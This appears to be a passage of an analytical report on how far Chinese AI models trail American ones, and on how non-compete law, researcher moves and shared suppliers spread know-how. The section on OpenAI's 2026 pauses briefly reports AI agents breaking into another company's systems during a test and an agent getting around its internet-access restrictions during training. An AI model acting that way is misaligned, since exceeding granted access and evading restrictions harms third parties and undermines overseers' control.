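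The ECI supports CAISI's estimate for this model. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 149.2 in the September table, within a point of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight and a half months before V4. But four other Chinese models already had higher scores, the best of them Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 at 151.0. By Epoch AI's method, China as a whole was only about five months behind when DeepSeek released V4, so CAISI's estimate of eight months may be good for DeepSeek but too long for China.

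The Council on Foreign Relations thought the gap between American and Chinese models might be widening. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, the gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) fell in one day from just over seven months to 4.4 months. Because one good model can cut the gap by almost three months, it's unwise to infer a trend from any single release.

One organisation's scores can give two different estimates of the same lead. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points. At 14 points a year, 8 points would be almost seven months. Most leading Chinese models have open weights, so part of the disagreement about how far China trails may come from how people convert scores into time.

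Together, the benchmark results support an American lead of roughly four to eight months. Stanford's figure is compatible with that, because a model six months behind can still write answers that ordinary users like almost as much as the leading model's.

### Models that companies haven't released

All these measurements use models that somebody outside the company could test. Companies may have better ones that they haven't released. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but didn't release it until April 2025. If we count from the announcement, xAI took more than six months to come within a point of it, not under three. (The version OpenAI released may have been better than the one it announced.)

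The gap measured from release dates is too small if American companies hold back finished models longer than Chinese companies do. For example, if American companies wait three months and Chinese companies wait one, a measured gap of six months is a true gap of eight. The measured leads between American companies would still be accurate if they all waited equally long.

Companies can also time their releases to spoil a rival's. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day, 5 February 2026. That was too little time to train a model in response, but either company could have brought forward one that was almost ready. The waits between American companies may therefore partly measure how fast they can react to a launch.

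Unreleased models matter most for the argument that a company could pull ahead in secret. A company that used its best model only for its own research, as Kokotajlo imagined, wouldn't appear as the leader in Epoch AI's data. The public record shows that no company has stayed far ahead while selling its best models to customers, but it can't rule out a large private lead.

### The pauses at OpenAI in 2026

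Two pauses at OpenAI were a chance to see what happens when a leading company stops training. After its AI agents broke into another company's systems during a test in July 2026, OpenAI paused some training of its newest models for two weeks in August. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026).

Nobody took a clear lead as a result. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its ECI score of 167 was about 4.5 points above Fable 5's and nearly 10 above Kimi K3's. On a separate index of coding ability, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 62 points each. OpenAI had probably finished most of the work on Astra before the pause, so the delay would be more likely to affect its next model.

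The second pause was broader than the first. An agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access on 20 September. OpenAI then said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate software tools, the Press Trust of India reported. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October.

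This time an American rival did move ahead, at least on one measure. In early September, Astra and Fable 5.1 both scored 53 on Artificial Analysis's general index. By the end of the month, Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. In a comparison cited by Xiaomi, the best Chinese open-weight model was Xiaomi's own, with about 46.

We would expect that order of events if the lead belonged to the country, but the pause didn't cause it. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident, and must have trained it well before then. Anthropic had also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer. If both leading American companies pause together, their relative positions may not change much, while Chinese companies have more time to catch up.

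By early October no Chinese company had passed OpenAI on these measures. Chinese companies were four to eight months behind, so none would pass OpenAI if it paused for two weeks or even a month. Anthropic easily could, because it had been only weeks behind OpenAI for much of the year.

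## California's ban on non-compete agreements and the spread of know-how

California's ban on non-competes may be one reason American AI companies have caught up with each other faster than Chinese companies have caught up with them. The rule is much older than the computer industry, and scholars disagree about how much of Silicon Valley's success it explains.

### What the law forbids

Section 16600 of the Business and Professions Code, in the California Legislature's *2024 California Code* (2024), voids any contract to the extent that it keeps someone out of a lawful job or business. The code makes a few exceptions, such as allowing people who sell a business to agree not to compete with it, and business partners to agree not to compete with the partnership after they leave. There is no such exception for ordinary employees, regardless of their pay or the length of the restriction.

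Two laws that took effect in January 2024 strengthened the ban. One, AB 1076, directs courts to read section 16600 broadly. It also makes it unlawful to include a void non-compete in an employment contract, and it required employers to tell staff who had already signed one that it had no force. Vaquill (2026), in an online guide to the law, gives a maximum civil penalty of $2,500 per violation. That is small compared with an AI researcher's pay, so the notice to staff probably matters more than the fine.

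The other law, the California Legislature's *CA SB699*, deals with contracts from outside the state. In the bill's findings, lawmakers claimed a strong interest in protecting anyone a California employer wants to hire, wherever that person lives. The bill created *Business and Professions Code section 16600.5*, under which a void non-compete is unenforceable wherever and whenever the employee signed it. An employer that tries to enforce one commits a civil violation, and the employee can sue.

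A company in Texas or London therefore can't expect a California court to enforce a departing researcher's non-compete. It can still go to a court at home, which may apply local law. Even so, the rule favours California, because it helps companies there hire from places where workers are less free to move between local employers.

### Why losing secrets might pay

The best-known argument that this rule built Silicon Valley is *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (Gilson, 1999), which compares the Valley with Route 128, the belt of technology companies outside Boston. Both grew up around great universities and with military money, but by the 1990s the Valley was far ahead. Gilson, a law professor, thought one cause was that Massachusetts enforced non-competes and California didn't.

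He asked why companies that depend on knowledge cluster in Silicon Valley when anyone can read a scientific result online the day it appears. His answer was that a published result leaves out much of the skill needed to make it work. This tacit knowledge spreads best when the person who has it changes jobs. In the 1970s the Valley's electronics firms lost more than 35 percent of their staff a year on average. In one comparison he cited, semiconductor engineers with patents changed jobs within the Valley eight times as often as similar engineers did around Route 128.

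Each company would still prefer to keep its own people. Suppose ten companies each find 10 useful ideas a year. If nobody can leave, each has only its own 10. If staff move freely and carry half of every company's ideas to all the others, each has its own 10 plus 45 from its neighbours. A company that kept its own staff while everyone else's moved would still have 55 ideas, but its rivals would have only 50. Every company therefore has the same reason to try this, and if they all succeed, each has only its own 10 ideas again.

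Gilson thought California's ban on non-compete agreements was a historical accident. The ban dates from the 1870s, when the new state was writing a legal code from a mix of Spanish, Mexican and English law, and it wasn't written with engineers in mind. It was already in place by the time there were technology companies that might have wanted non-competes.

In this example, a company outside the valley with the same talent has 10 ideas. The ten companies inside the valley are level with one another and far ahead of the outsider. If the outsider were in another country, this would be a national lead, although Gilson was comparing two American regions and made no claim about countries.

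He also warned other states against simply copying the rule. A company that expects to lose its discoveries has less reason to fund research, and he thought the balance between this drawback and the benefit of spreading know-how would differ by industry.

### Do people really move more?

Gilson compared only two regions, and they differed in many ways. AnnaLee Saxenian, whose study he relied on, attributed the difference between them to culture. She wrote that starting a company carried the highest prestige in Silicon Valley, while people in New England valued loyalty to an employer. Gilson replied that the law came first and shaped the culture, but a comparison of two places can't settle that.

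*Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer, 2006), a later study, compared more places, using a monthly household survey to follow college-educated men in the computer industry. Those in Silicon Valley changed employers more often than those in computer clusters outside California, at a rate roughly 40 percent above the sample average. Men in California's other computer clusters changed employers about as often as those in the Valley, which suggests that the state's law had some effect and that the Valley's culture wasn't the only cause.

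Outside the computer industry, however, Californians changed jobs no more often than other Americans, even though the ban covers nearly every occupation. So the law seems to matter only where people already have strong reasons to move. Unlike Gilson, Fallick and his co-authors thought job-hopping helps a cluster by moving talent towards the firms with the best innovations. If that's the main effect, free movement could lengthen a company's lead, because the leading firm would attract its rivals' engineers.

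Hawaii's later ban on non-competes, which took effect in July 2015 and covered only technology workers, was closer to an experiment. *Locked In?* (Balasubramanian, Chang and colleagues, 2022) compared these workers with people in other Hawaiian industries and with technology workers in other states. It found that the ban raised mobility by 11 percent and the pay of new hires by about 4 percent. Average pay for all technology workers rose by less than 1 percent, which makes sense because the ban applied only to new contracts. But the rise in mobility looks surprisingly large, because the data end less than two years after the ban, when many workers must still have had old contracts. Hawaii is also small and has few technology companies.

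A study followed technology workers in thirty states between 1991 and 2008. Eight years after starting a job in a state with average enforcement of non-competes, workers had held about 8 percent fewer jobs and earned 4.6 percent less in total than similar workers who started in a state that didn't enforce them. Workers in strict states were also more likely to move to another state while staying in the same industry, perhaps to escape their contracts. Non-competes can therefore push know-how out of a region as well as keep it inside a company.

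### Do more moves produce more ideas?

Frequent job changes don't necessarily make anyone more inventive. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023), in *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, tested whether they do by using changes in state law between 1991 and 2014. Their data include yearly scores for each state on seven aspects of how easily an employer can enforce a non-compete. Most of the changes came from court rulings on individual disputes, so they were unlikely to be responses to a boom or slump in local technology. In 2002, for example, a Virginia judge held that an employer had to offer more than continued employment in return for a non-compete signed after the employee started work.

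The study compared states that changed their non-compete law with eleven that never did, from four years before each change to ten years after it. It counted patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. An average-sized move towards stricter enforcement cut this measure by 16 to 18 percent, and the effect grew over the decade. The measure fell in ten of the fifteen states studied individually.

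Stricter enforcement also reduced inventors' moves between employers, but only by about 3.5 percent. The technology fields with the largest falls in mobility also had the largest falls in patenting, in a ratio of nearly one to one. At that ratio, a 3.5 percent fall in moves would explain a fall in patents of about 3 percent, roughly a fifth of the total. Some of the rest may reflect weaker start-ups, since new businesses in innovative industries created 7 percent fewer jobs when enforcement tightened.

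Johnson and colleagues tested more directly whether know-how spreads between companies. They separated patents that cite another American company from those that cite only the inventor's own company, universities, governments or foreigners. They estimate that an average tightening of non-compete rules cuts the first group by about 12 percent and the second by about 4 percent. We would expect this pattern if non-competes keep ideas from passing between American companies. But the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance over the full ten years, and the evidence for it is weak even over the first five.

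Reinmuth and Rockall (2023), in *Innovation through Inventor Mobility*, also found that stricter enforcement of non-competes reduced innovation, with larger effects for the most novel patents. They concluded that a lack of new companies couldn't explain the whole reduction and that slower flows of knowledge were the likely cause. The agreement between the two studies is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than two independent results would be, because both rely on many of the same legal changes and on the same scholar's method for scoring state law.

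California's patenting grew so fast during the 1990s that Johnson and his co-authors could find no comparable state, so they left its one small legal change out of their main estimates, along with Washington's. Adding the omitted states back made the estimated effect, if anything, larger. But the study measures the effects of modest legal changes in states that enforce non-competes to some degree, so applying its results to a total ban in the place with the most technology companies requires extrapolation.

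### The case for letting companies hold on to people

Opponents of a ban think Gilson's history overstates the law's role. Engineers around Route 128 also moved between jobs and founded spin-offs during the minicomputer boom of the 1970s and 1980s. Then personal computers replaced minicomputers, which hurt Boston's leading companies and helped California's. That shift would have happened under any employment law. Boston later recovered, especially in the life sciences, while Massachusetts continued to enforce non-competes.

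The job-hopping studies partly answer this: engineers may have changed jobs around Boston, but they did so a good deal less than in California. The patent studies can't test the minicomputer explanation, because their data begin in 1991, when Silicon Valley had already pulled ahead. It seems quite possible that the Valley would have overtaken Route 128 even if California had enforced non-competes.

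Opponents of the ban argue that a company will train people and pay for research only if it can keep some of the benefit. If a competitor could hire away the whole team the day after a breakthrough, the company would do better to wait for someone else to make one. They therefore think courts should enforce non-competes that are reasonable in length and scope, as courts in most American states have traditionally done.

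Johnson and his co-authors found that the opponents are right about spending. Among publicly traded companies, an average tightening of the law raised research spending relative to assets by about 10 percent. But the same companies' patents, weighted by citations, fell by about 32 percent, so they spent more but produced fewer inventions of the kind that people patent.

That qualification matters for AI, because a company that can keep its staff from leaving may choose secrecy over a patent. In a test of company reports, mentions of trade secrets barely changed after enforcement tightened. But about 87 percent of the reports already mentioned valuable trade secrets, and a yes-or-no measure can't show that a company with ten secrets now has fifty. Patents for drugs and medical devices are a better check, because companies patent these products almost routinely to stop rivals from copying them.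 Those patents fell, though the result is only marginally significant. AI companies keep many of their most valuable training methods secret, so patent counts are a weak guide to how non-competes would affect them.

### What a Californian company can still enforce

Opponents of a ban also argue that California companies have other ways to hold on to people and secrets. Employees sign confidentiality agreements that still bind them after they leave, and they usually assign their inventions to the employer. Trade-secret law lets a company sue former employees who take its secrets and competitors that knowingly use them.

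Google's dispute with Uber shows how heavy the penalties can be for an engineer accused of taking technology from an employer. Google sued in February 2017 over technology that it said Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on its self-driving cars, had stolen before he left to found a start-up. Uber had bought the start-up for $680 million. The judge ordered Levandowski off the projects in question while the case went on. Uber settled for $245 million soon after the trial began, and arbitrators separately made an interim award to Google of $127 million against Levandowski, which left him worse off than sitting out a year under a non-compete would have.

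But Google needed evidence that somebody had taken something. A non-compete stops a researcher from working for a rival even if she takes only her experience, which is the case that matters most for tacit knowledge. Gilson worried about a doctrine called inevitable disclosure, under which a judge can bar someone from a new job because she couldn't avoid using her old employer's secrets there. The doctrine would make trade-secret law work like a non-compete that the employee never signed, but California's courts have rejected it.

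AI companies have tested these limits in court. In August 2025, xAI sued a former engineer, accusing him of copying confidential files before taking a job at OpenAI, and a judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI there. A month later, xAI sued OpenAI, claiming that it had hired several xAI employees to obtain xAI's secrets. The judge dismissed that complaint in February 2026 but allowed xAI to amend it. She found that xAI had accused former employees of taking information but had alleged too little to show that OpenAI encouraged them or used what they took.

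On that reasoning, hiring a rival's engineers isn't wrongful in itself, even if one or two of them behaved badly when they left. A company could probably claim its recipe for a frontier model as a trade secret, but a researcher who remembers the recipe leaves no copied files for a court to examine. The law protects documents and code much better than it protects an idea that several people could plausibly have had.

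Deferred pay may do more than lawsuits to keep researchers from leaving. Suppose a company promises a researcher shares worth $20 million, a quarter of them after each year of work. If she leaves after one year, she gives up $15 million. California allows this as long as the shares depend on her staying, but a company generally can't punish her for joining a competitor by taking back what she has already earned. The state has also begun to restrict contracts that make employees repay money when they quit, in what Vaquill calls its "stay-or-pay statute". A rival that wants her badly enough can replace the $15 million, so deferred pay slows down poorer competitors most and may do little to stop a company like Google or Meta from hiring the people it wants.

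### Other places, other rules

Washington State, home of Microsoft and Amazon, enforces non-competes only against employees who earn more than about $125,000 a year, which includes nearly every AI researcher. Courts there presume that non-competes longer than eighteen months are unreasonable. In 2026 the legislature passed a near-total ban, due to take effect in mid-2027, that would bring the state close to California's position.

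The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal competition law, adopted a nationwide ban on non-compete agreements in April 2024, but a court in Texas set it aside that August. The commission appealed, then dropped the appeal in September 2025, so the law on non-competes still varies from state to state.

English courts enforce a non-compete if it goes no further than the employer reasonably needs. Google DeepMind reportedly uses non-competes of six to twelve months for some of its staff in Britain, and pays them during that time. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by 14 points a year, so a researcher who waits a year comes back with knowledge from models about 14 points below the frontier. Of the record-setting models in the earlier table that an American rival has since matched, all but GPT-4 were matched within about seven months. By the time the researcher starts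 her new job, her new employer may well have worked out or surpassed most of what she could have told it.

A long non-compete destroys the value of the particular secrets a researcher knows. Her general skill ages less, so the agreement only delays its use. Knowing how to tell whether a training run is going wrong, or which experiments are a waste of time, is probably still useful after a year.

Chinese law allows non-competes of up to two years for senior managers, senior technical staff and others who handle secrets, as long as the employer pays them monthly. If Chinese AI companies use non-competes heavily, ideas should spread more slowly among them than among companies in San Francisco. In the two-country example, if ideas took nine months instead of three to spread among the foreign companies, the national lead would grow from 2.85 months to 3.75.

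This probably exaggerates what the law does in China. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot publish the weights of many of their models, and rivals can learn from these without hiring anyone. Their best scores in September 2026 were also within about two points of each other, so none of them seems to have kept much from the other two for long.

### From a state's rule to a country's lead

California's ban on non-compete agreements removes a delay that a researcher would otherwise face whether she was joining a company across the street or one in Beijing or Paris. Moving abroad is still harder because of the visa, the language and the children's school, and because most of the jobs she might want are nearby. Since most people who leave an AI company in San Francisco join another in the area, the ban speeds the spread of know-how between local companies far more often than it speeds its spread abroad.

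This makes it plausible that the law helps keep company leads short. Its effect on the national lead is less direct. If non-competes slowed the spread of ideas among home companies more than they slowed it to foreign ones, the best foreign company would be closer behind, as the two-country example showed earlier. The country might also produce fewer ideas. Johnson and his co-authors estimated that if every state tightened its non-compete rules by an average amount, patenting nationwide would fall by 23 percent. If the home companies in the example found 23 percent fewer ideas and every delay stayed the same, the national lead would fall from 2.85 months to 2 months. Patents aren't AI research ideas, and the two-month figure isn't a forecast, but the calculation suggests that the effect on the number of ideas could matter as much as the effect on delay.

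The estimate for the whole country is larger than the one for a single state, which suggests that when one state's inventors produce less, inventors in the same field in other states do too, presumably because they build on each other's work. Johnson and colleagues report that Reinmuth and Rockall looked for such effects along the routes inventors take between states and found none. If ideas cross state lines without people moving, some presumably reach other countries the same way. None of these studies measured whether stricter American non-competes hurt inventors abroad, though that comparison would be the most informative about national leads.

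The law also fits the record of AI models only loosely. It has hardly changed since 2023, while the gap between American and Chinese models has ranged from about 4 to 14 months. Meta hires under the same rule as OpenAI and Anthropic but hasn't caught up with them. Without the ban, American companies would still have more chips than Chinese ones, and most of the researchers they hope to poach would still live within an hour's drive. A state's employment law can help nearby companies keep up with one another, but they need other advantages to lead the rest of the world.

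## Researchers who move between AI companies

California law lets a researcher start work at a rival the day after she resigns. The rival's gain depends on what she knows and whether her new colleagues can use it.

### What a researcher takes with her

According to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*, the most sought-after researchers bring good judgement about which ideas to pursue, experience running enormous experiments and the ability to attract other scientists. Experience with large experiments is especially hard to get elsewhere. A training run on tens of thousands of chips can fail in ways that never show up on a hundred, and few companies can afford the failed runs from which people learn to spot the signs early.

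A researcher also knows what didn't work, which companies seldom publish. Suppose a company can think of ten ways to improve its training method. Only one of them works, and each trial takes two weeks and $4 million of compute. If the company tries them in random order, it will need 5.5 trials on average to find the one that works. Now suppose it first hires someone who saw six of the other nine fail at her old company. She can tell it to skip those six without copying any files, which leaves four candidates and lowers the average to 2.5 trials. The company saves an average of $12 million and six weeks.

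A researcher's advice to her new company can be wrong. An approach may have failed because of a bug, or because the experiment was too small, and a company that rejects it on her word will miss an idea that works. If the same people keep moving among a few companies, those companies may come to share mistakes as well as discoveries.

Know-how can leak even through people who never change jobs, because a candidate may tell a rival a good deal about her current work in an interview and then turn down the offer. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that Apple is suing OpenAI, which employs more than 400 former Apple staff. Apple alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information out of job candidates.

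### Who has moved

American AI companies have always exchanged researchers. OpenAI hired many of its early staff from Google Brain, then one of Google's research laboratories, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in the winter of 2020–21. The founders included Tom Brown, the GPT-3 paper's lead author, and Jared Kaplan, who had studied how a model's performance grows with its size. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) explains that both companies then used Kaplan's analysis to plan their models. OpenAI had published the analysis, but few people had as much practice applying it.

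In mid-2025 Meta hired heavily from OpenAI and other companies for a new superintelligence group. It reportedly offered leading researchers between $200 million and $500 million each. Several of its prized recruits soon left, some for OpenAI.

Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, had similar trouble keeping people. In January 2026 three members of its founding team, Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, returned to OpenAI (Kahn and Goldman, 2026, *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup*). Another founder, Andrew Tulloch, had already gone to Meta. By the summer Zoph was leaving OpenAI for a second time.

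In June 2026 Noam Shazeer left Google DeepMind for OpenAI. He had co-led work on Google's Gemini models and helped to invent the transformer. Within days John Jumper left DeepMind for Anthropic. Jumper shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, so he could probably tell Anthropic less about training language models than Shazeer could tell OpenAI. In August Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and three senior colleagues left to found a company. Anthropic also lost Cat Wu, the head of product for its programming tool Claude Code, to OpenAI in November 2026, as dawn.fi's *Claude Codesta vastannut pomo loikkasi OpenAI:lle* (2026) reported.

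Famous researchers' moves may not be typical of the rest of the workforce. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Of the people who left Google DeepMind in the previous twelve months, 60 percent went to three American rivals: 25 percent to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI.

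Zeki also found that Google DeepMind hired about twelve people for each one it lost in the spring of 2023, but only about two in the summer of 2026. In 2025 the ratio of hires to departures was 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic. Fast growth raises this ratio even if staff are no more likely to stay. Anthropic's technical staff has grown by about 152 percent a year and OpenAI's by 97 percent. If both companies grew at those rates in 2025, Anthropic lost about 7 people for every 100 it had at the start of the year, and OpenAI lost about 21. Anthropic still lost a smaller share of its staff, so it probably learns more from its rivals' former staff than they learn from Anthropic's.

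These figures give a rough idea of how long a secret might last. Suppose k people know it, a fraction q of them leave each year, and a fraction s of those who leave join a particular rival. If people leave independently and at a steady rate, then on average:

Months until the rival hires someone who knows the secret = 12 ÷ (k × q × s)

If 200 people know a secret, 10 percent of them leave each year and a quarter of those who leave join the same rival, that rival hires someone who knows the secret every 2.4 months on average. If only 20 people know it, the average wait is two years. A company can therefore keep a few ideas secret for a long time by telling hardly anyone, but not a method that hundreds of its engineers use every day.

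Estimates of how much researchers move between AI companies depend on who is counted. Fletcher and Khan mapped about 60 leading figures across some 40 organisations and found OpenAI at the centre. Zeki leaves out managers and executives, so Wu's move wouldn't appear in its data. Economists who search job records for AI-related words count more than a million American AI workers, most of whom have never trained a frontier model.

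### Movement between ordinary firms

Two large studies have used such job records to examine what companies gain from hiring AI workers. In *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used about 535 million employment records to follow moves between publicly listed firms from 2010 to 2022. They counted a job as AI work if its title or description contained any of 213 terms. They ranked the firms with PageRank, which places a firm higher if it hires from other highly ranked firms.

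AI hiring became more concentrated, with the share of AI workers hired by the top tenth of firms by AI hiring rising from 56 percent in 2010 to 73 percent in 2022. But the leading firms changed more often than in other kinds of work. In the United States, about 73 percent of the top tenth by PageRank in the network for AI jobs stayed in that group from one year to the next, compared with about 90 percent in the network for non-AI jobs. That would fit a country that stays ahead while its companies change places, although a typical firm in the data uses AI in its business and isn't competing to build the best model.

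Firms that rose sharply in the ranking were later worth about 10 percent more than similar firms that hadn't, with an uncertainty range of about 1 to 21 percent. They had no clear gain in profits. Investors may have valued the knowledge that new staff brought, or good prospects may have attracted both investors and staff. Li and colleagues note that they didn't measure the transfer of knowledge directly.

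Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, came closer to measuring it. They used about 460 million US job records from 2010 to 2023 to work out where 3,502 public companies had hired their AI workers. For each company they calculated an "AI pool":

AI pool = Σ (AI workers at source i ÷ all workers at source i) × pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the company's AI hires that came from source i. A company that hired half its AI workers from a firm where 1 percent of staff worked on AI and half from a firm where 3 percent did would have a pool of 2 percent. Wang and colleagues then tested whether companies with larger pools had higher sales than others in the same industry with the same staff, capital and materials.

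The estimated effect was small, at about 0.5 percent, which means that doubling the pool goes with roughly a third of one percent more sales. This total benefit was smaller than the 2 to 3 percent that earlier studies had found for ordinary IT staff. Wang and colleagues call the AI effect two to three times larger because they measure the benefit relative to the number of workers, and AI workers made up only 0.2 percent of the workforce, compared with 2 percent for IT.

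They also found that the gains came mainly from hiring out of companies that had "flat" hierarchies or experimented rapidly. Their measure of flatness is doubtful. It divides a company's number of employees by its number of management levels, which is capped at twelve. A company with 120,000 employees and twelve levels scores 10,000, while a start-up with 50 employees and two levels scores 25. The result may partly reflect gains from hiring out of large companies.

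Neither study shows how fast secrets travel between frontier laboratories. OpenAI and Anthropic weren't publicly traded in those years, so the studies don't measure what either company gained from its hires. Li and colleagues also treat all of Alphabet, Google's parent company, as one firm, and include only moves between firms with headquarters in the same market (the United States, Europe or Southeast Asia). Their data therefore leave out moves between American and European firms, and all moves involving Chinese firms.

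### Does hiring help a company catch up?

The histories of individual companies are closer to the question, though there are few of them. The results below combine dates and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index with the news reports:

| Company | Where key people came from | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | OpenAI, 2020–21 | Took the record in February 2024 |
| xAI | Google DeepMind and OpenAI, 2023 | Came within a point of the record in July 2025 |
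| Mistral | Google DeepMind and Meta, 2023 | In April 2026, level with OpenAI's best model of December 2024 |
| Thinking Machines | OpenAI, from late 2024 | Had released one product by January 2026, a tool for adjusting other people's models |
| Meta | OpenAI and others, mid-2025 | About six months behind the leader in September 2026 |

Anthropic needed three years to take the record, and xAI needed a little over two to get close. Both were new companies that first had to raise money and find chips, so an established company might be faster.

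Meta already had money, chips and thousands of engineers, which makes it a better test. None of its models had held the record at any time since March 2023. In September 2026, about fourteen months after the hiring began, its best model was still a little over six months behind Anthropic's.

Meta's score was about 5 points above GPT-5's, which OpenAI released in August 2025, soon after the recruits had left. This is roughly what we'd expect if a researcher brings knowledge of her old company's work up to the day she resigns. Her new employer can use it to reach the old company's level, but by then the old company has made further progress. To keep up, Meta would need to keep hiring people who had recently left its competitors, and some of its recruits were leaving Meta.

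But we can't credit the recruits with all of Meta's progress. A company that can offer one person $200 million can also buy a lot of chips, and Meta's existing staff would have made some progress anyway. Moonshot and Alibaba scored higher than Meta without a comparable group of recruits from OpenAI. Meta also cut more than 600 jobs from its AI division in October 2025. Wang and colleagues cite the cuts as a sign that a company can employ excellent people without using their knowledge well.

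Several founders of Thinking Machines, by contrast, had led the final stages of training for OpenAI's GPT-4o, so the company had the know-how but not OpenAI's computing clusters. Kahn and Goldman suggest that a shortage of compute helped drive people away, along with better pay elsewhere and doubts about the product.

Researchers also go where they expect success. Anthropic was attracting people from Google DeepMind while its models were doing well and its staff expected a share sale. The fact that many people joined Anthropic while it was ahead doesn't alone tell us whether the hiring caused the lead or the lead attracted the hires. Heavy movement also disrupts work. Projects stall when key people leave, and a team that has learned to work together loses some of its value when a rival hires half of it.

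### Moving between countries

A country's lead depends much more on where researchers go than on how often they move. In the two-country example, suppose researchers who find 2 ideas a month leave the leading company. If they join its home rival, the company lead falls from 0.3 months to 0.18, but the national lead falls only from 2.85 months to 2.79. If they join the best foreign company instead, the national lead falls to 2.49 months, even before counting any secrets they take with them.

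American laboratories depend heavily on people who could make the second kind of move. At NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, about 35 percent of authors from American institutions have a Chinese undergraduate degree, as many as have an American one, according to *China is winning the AI talent race*.

Most Chinese researchers who settled in the United States have stayed. Carnegie Endowment (2025) researchers followed up on a sample of 675 authors from the 2019 conference and found that 87 percent of the Chinese-born authors who had been working in America were still there in 2025. Younger researchers seem more willing to return. *The Economist* found that 12 percent of Chinese authors with graduate degrees from abroad had returned in 2019, compared with 28 percent in 2025, according to The Business Times' *归国者* ("The Returnees"). The two results are compatible because the 28 percent includes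 recent graduates and people who studied outside America.

Some of the returnees are senior. Wu Yonghui left Google DeepMind for ByteDance, Yao Shunyu left OpenAI to become Tencent's chief AI scientist, and Zhou Hao, who had led reinforcement learning for Gemini, joined Alibaba in January 2026. Chinese recruiters are looking for more. When Meta announced layoffs in April, one Beijing headhunter quickly booked a flight to California, according to Mint's *China's best and brightest tech talent is going back to China*.

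The number of researchers moving from the United States to China is still small. Three recruitment firms told the *Financial Times* that they had helped more than thirty make the move in twelve months, up from a handful the year before, according to VietNamNet's *Lý do các nhà khoa học AI hàng đầu ồ ạt rời*. If all thirty came from the 20,900 people whom Zeki tracks, a secret that 200 people know would take about three and a half years to reach China this way, compared with 2.4 months to reach a particular US rival. The recruiters' count is certainly incomplete, but even if three times as many researchers moved, the secret would take more than a year to reach China.

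Chinese companies have been only four to eight months behind, so they can't be relying mainly on returning staff for closely held ideas. Returnees could still bring methods that thousands of American engineers know, or general skill in running a lab. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate in America and worked at Google Brain and Meta before he started the company in 2023.

DeepSeek is the best evidence that a company can do without such experience. The Hoover Institution traced the careers of the 356 people credited on DeepSeek's seven main papers, up to the V4 paper in April 2026. More than half had never worked or studied outside China. Author lists don't show who had the important ideas, and most of those who had trained in the United States had since returned to China. Still, DeepSeek, with a staff trained mostly in China, passed OpenAI's first small reasoning model before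 any of OpenAI's American rivals did.

France is also evidence against movement as the main explanation. Mistral's three founders came from the European research offices of Google DeepMind and Meta, and Mistral now competes for some of the European researchers that Google DeepMind used to dominate in hiring. It can recruit people with frontier experience far more easily than DeepSeek can, yet it is much further behind the United States than the best Chinese companies are. If the movement of researchers largely determined the gap between countries, France should be closer to the United States than China is.

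China and the United States are both making it harder for AI researchers to travel between them. Since early 2025, Chinese officials have advised leading AI experts not to travel to the United States, according to *The Wall Street Journal*. They also reportedly barred two executives of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, from leaving China while they investigated the company's possible sale to Meta. Officials objected that Manus had taken 40 core technical staff and their data abroad. These limits protect Chinese secrets, but they also keep Chinese researchers away from the United States, where they would be most likely to hear American secrets.

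The United States mostly makes it harder for people to enter. The Trump administration has proposed a fee of $103,265 for a new H-1B visa, which employers use to hire skilled foreigners. A company that pays a researcher millions will hardly notice the fee, though a small start-up might. A visa refusal or long delay could matter more, because the researcher may take a job with a Chinese company instead.

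The supply of new researchers may already be shifting. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a study of more than 10,000 authors at NeurIPS in 2025. The study placed 41 percent in China and 34 percent in the United States. Three years earlier, the United States had led by 46 percent to 27. Conference papers give a poor picture of secretive American companies, and Chinese academics have strong career reasons to publish at NeurIPS. But a country also needs to find more useful ideas than its rivals to stay ahead, and the American advantage in people looks smaller than it was.

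An official at Tsinghua University in Beijing told the *Financial Times* that about 20 percent of its engineering graduates now apply for doctorates in America, down from 50 percent before the pandemic. Most of the missing applicants would have needed years of training before they could lead research at a frontier company, so the loss may not affect American companies until the 2030s.

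## Shared investors, cloud providers and chip suppliers

Two AI companies can affect each other's progress without exchanging any staff if they rely on the same investor, cloud provider or chip supplier. These ties work in three separate ways. A shared partner may tell one company what it has learned from the other. It may sell both the same new chips in the same month, so that they improve together without learning anything from each other. If it owns part of each, it loses money when one drives the other out of business, so it has a reason to keep both going.

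A shared investor, cloud provider or chip supplier can keep AI companies in one country close together in capability. It gives the country a lead only if foreign companies can't work with the same partner on the same terms.

### Who depends on whom

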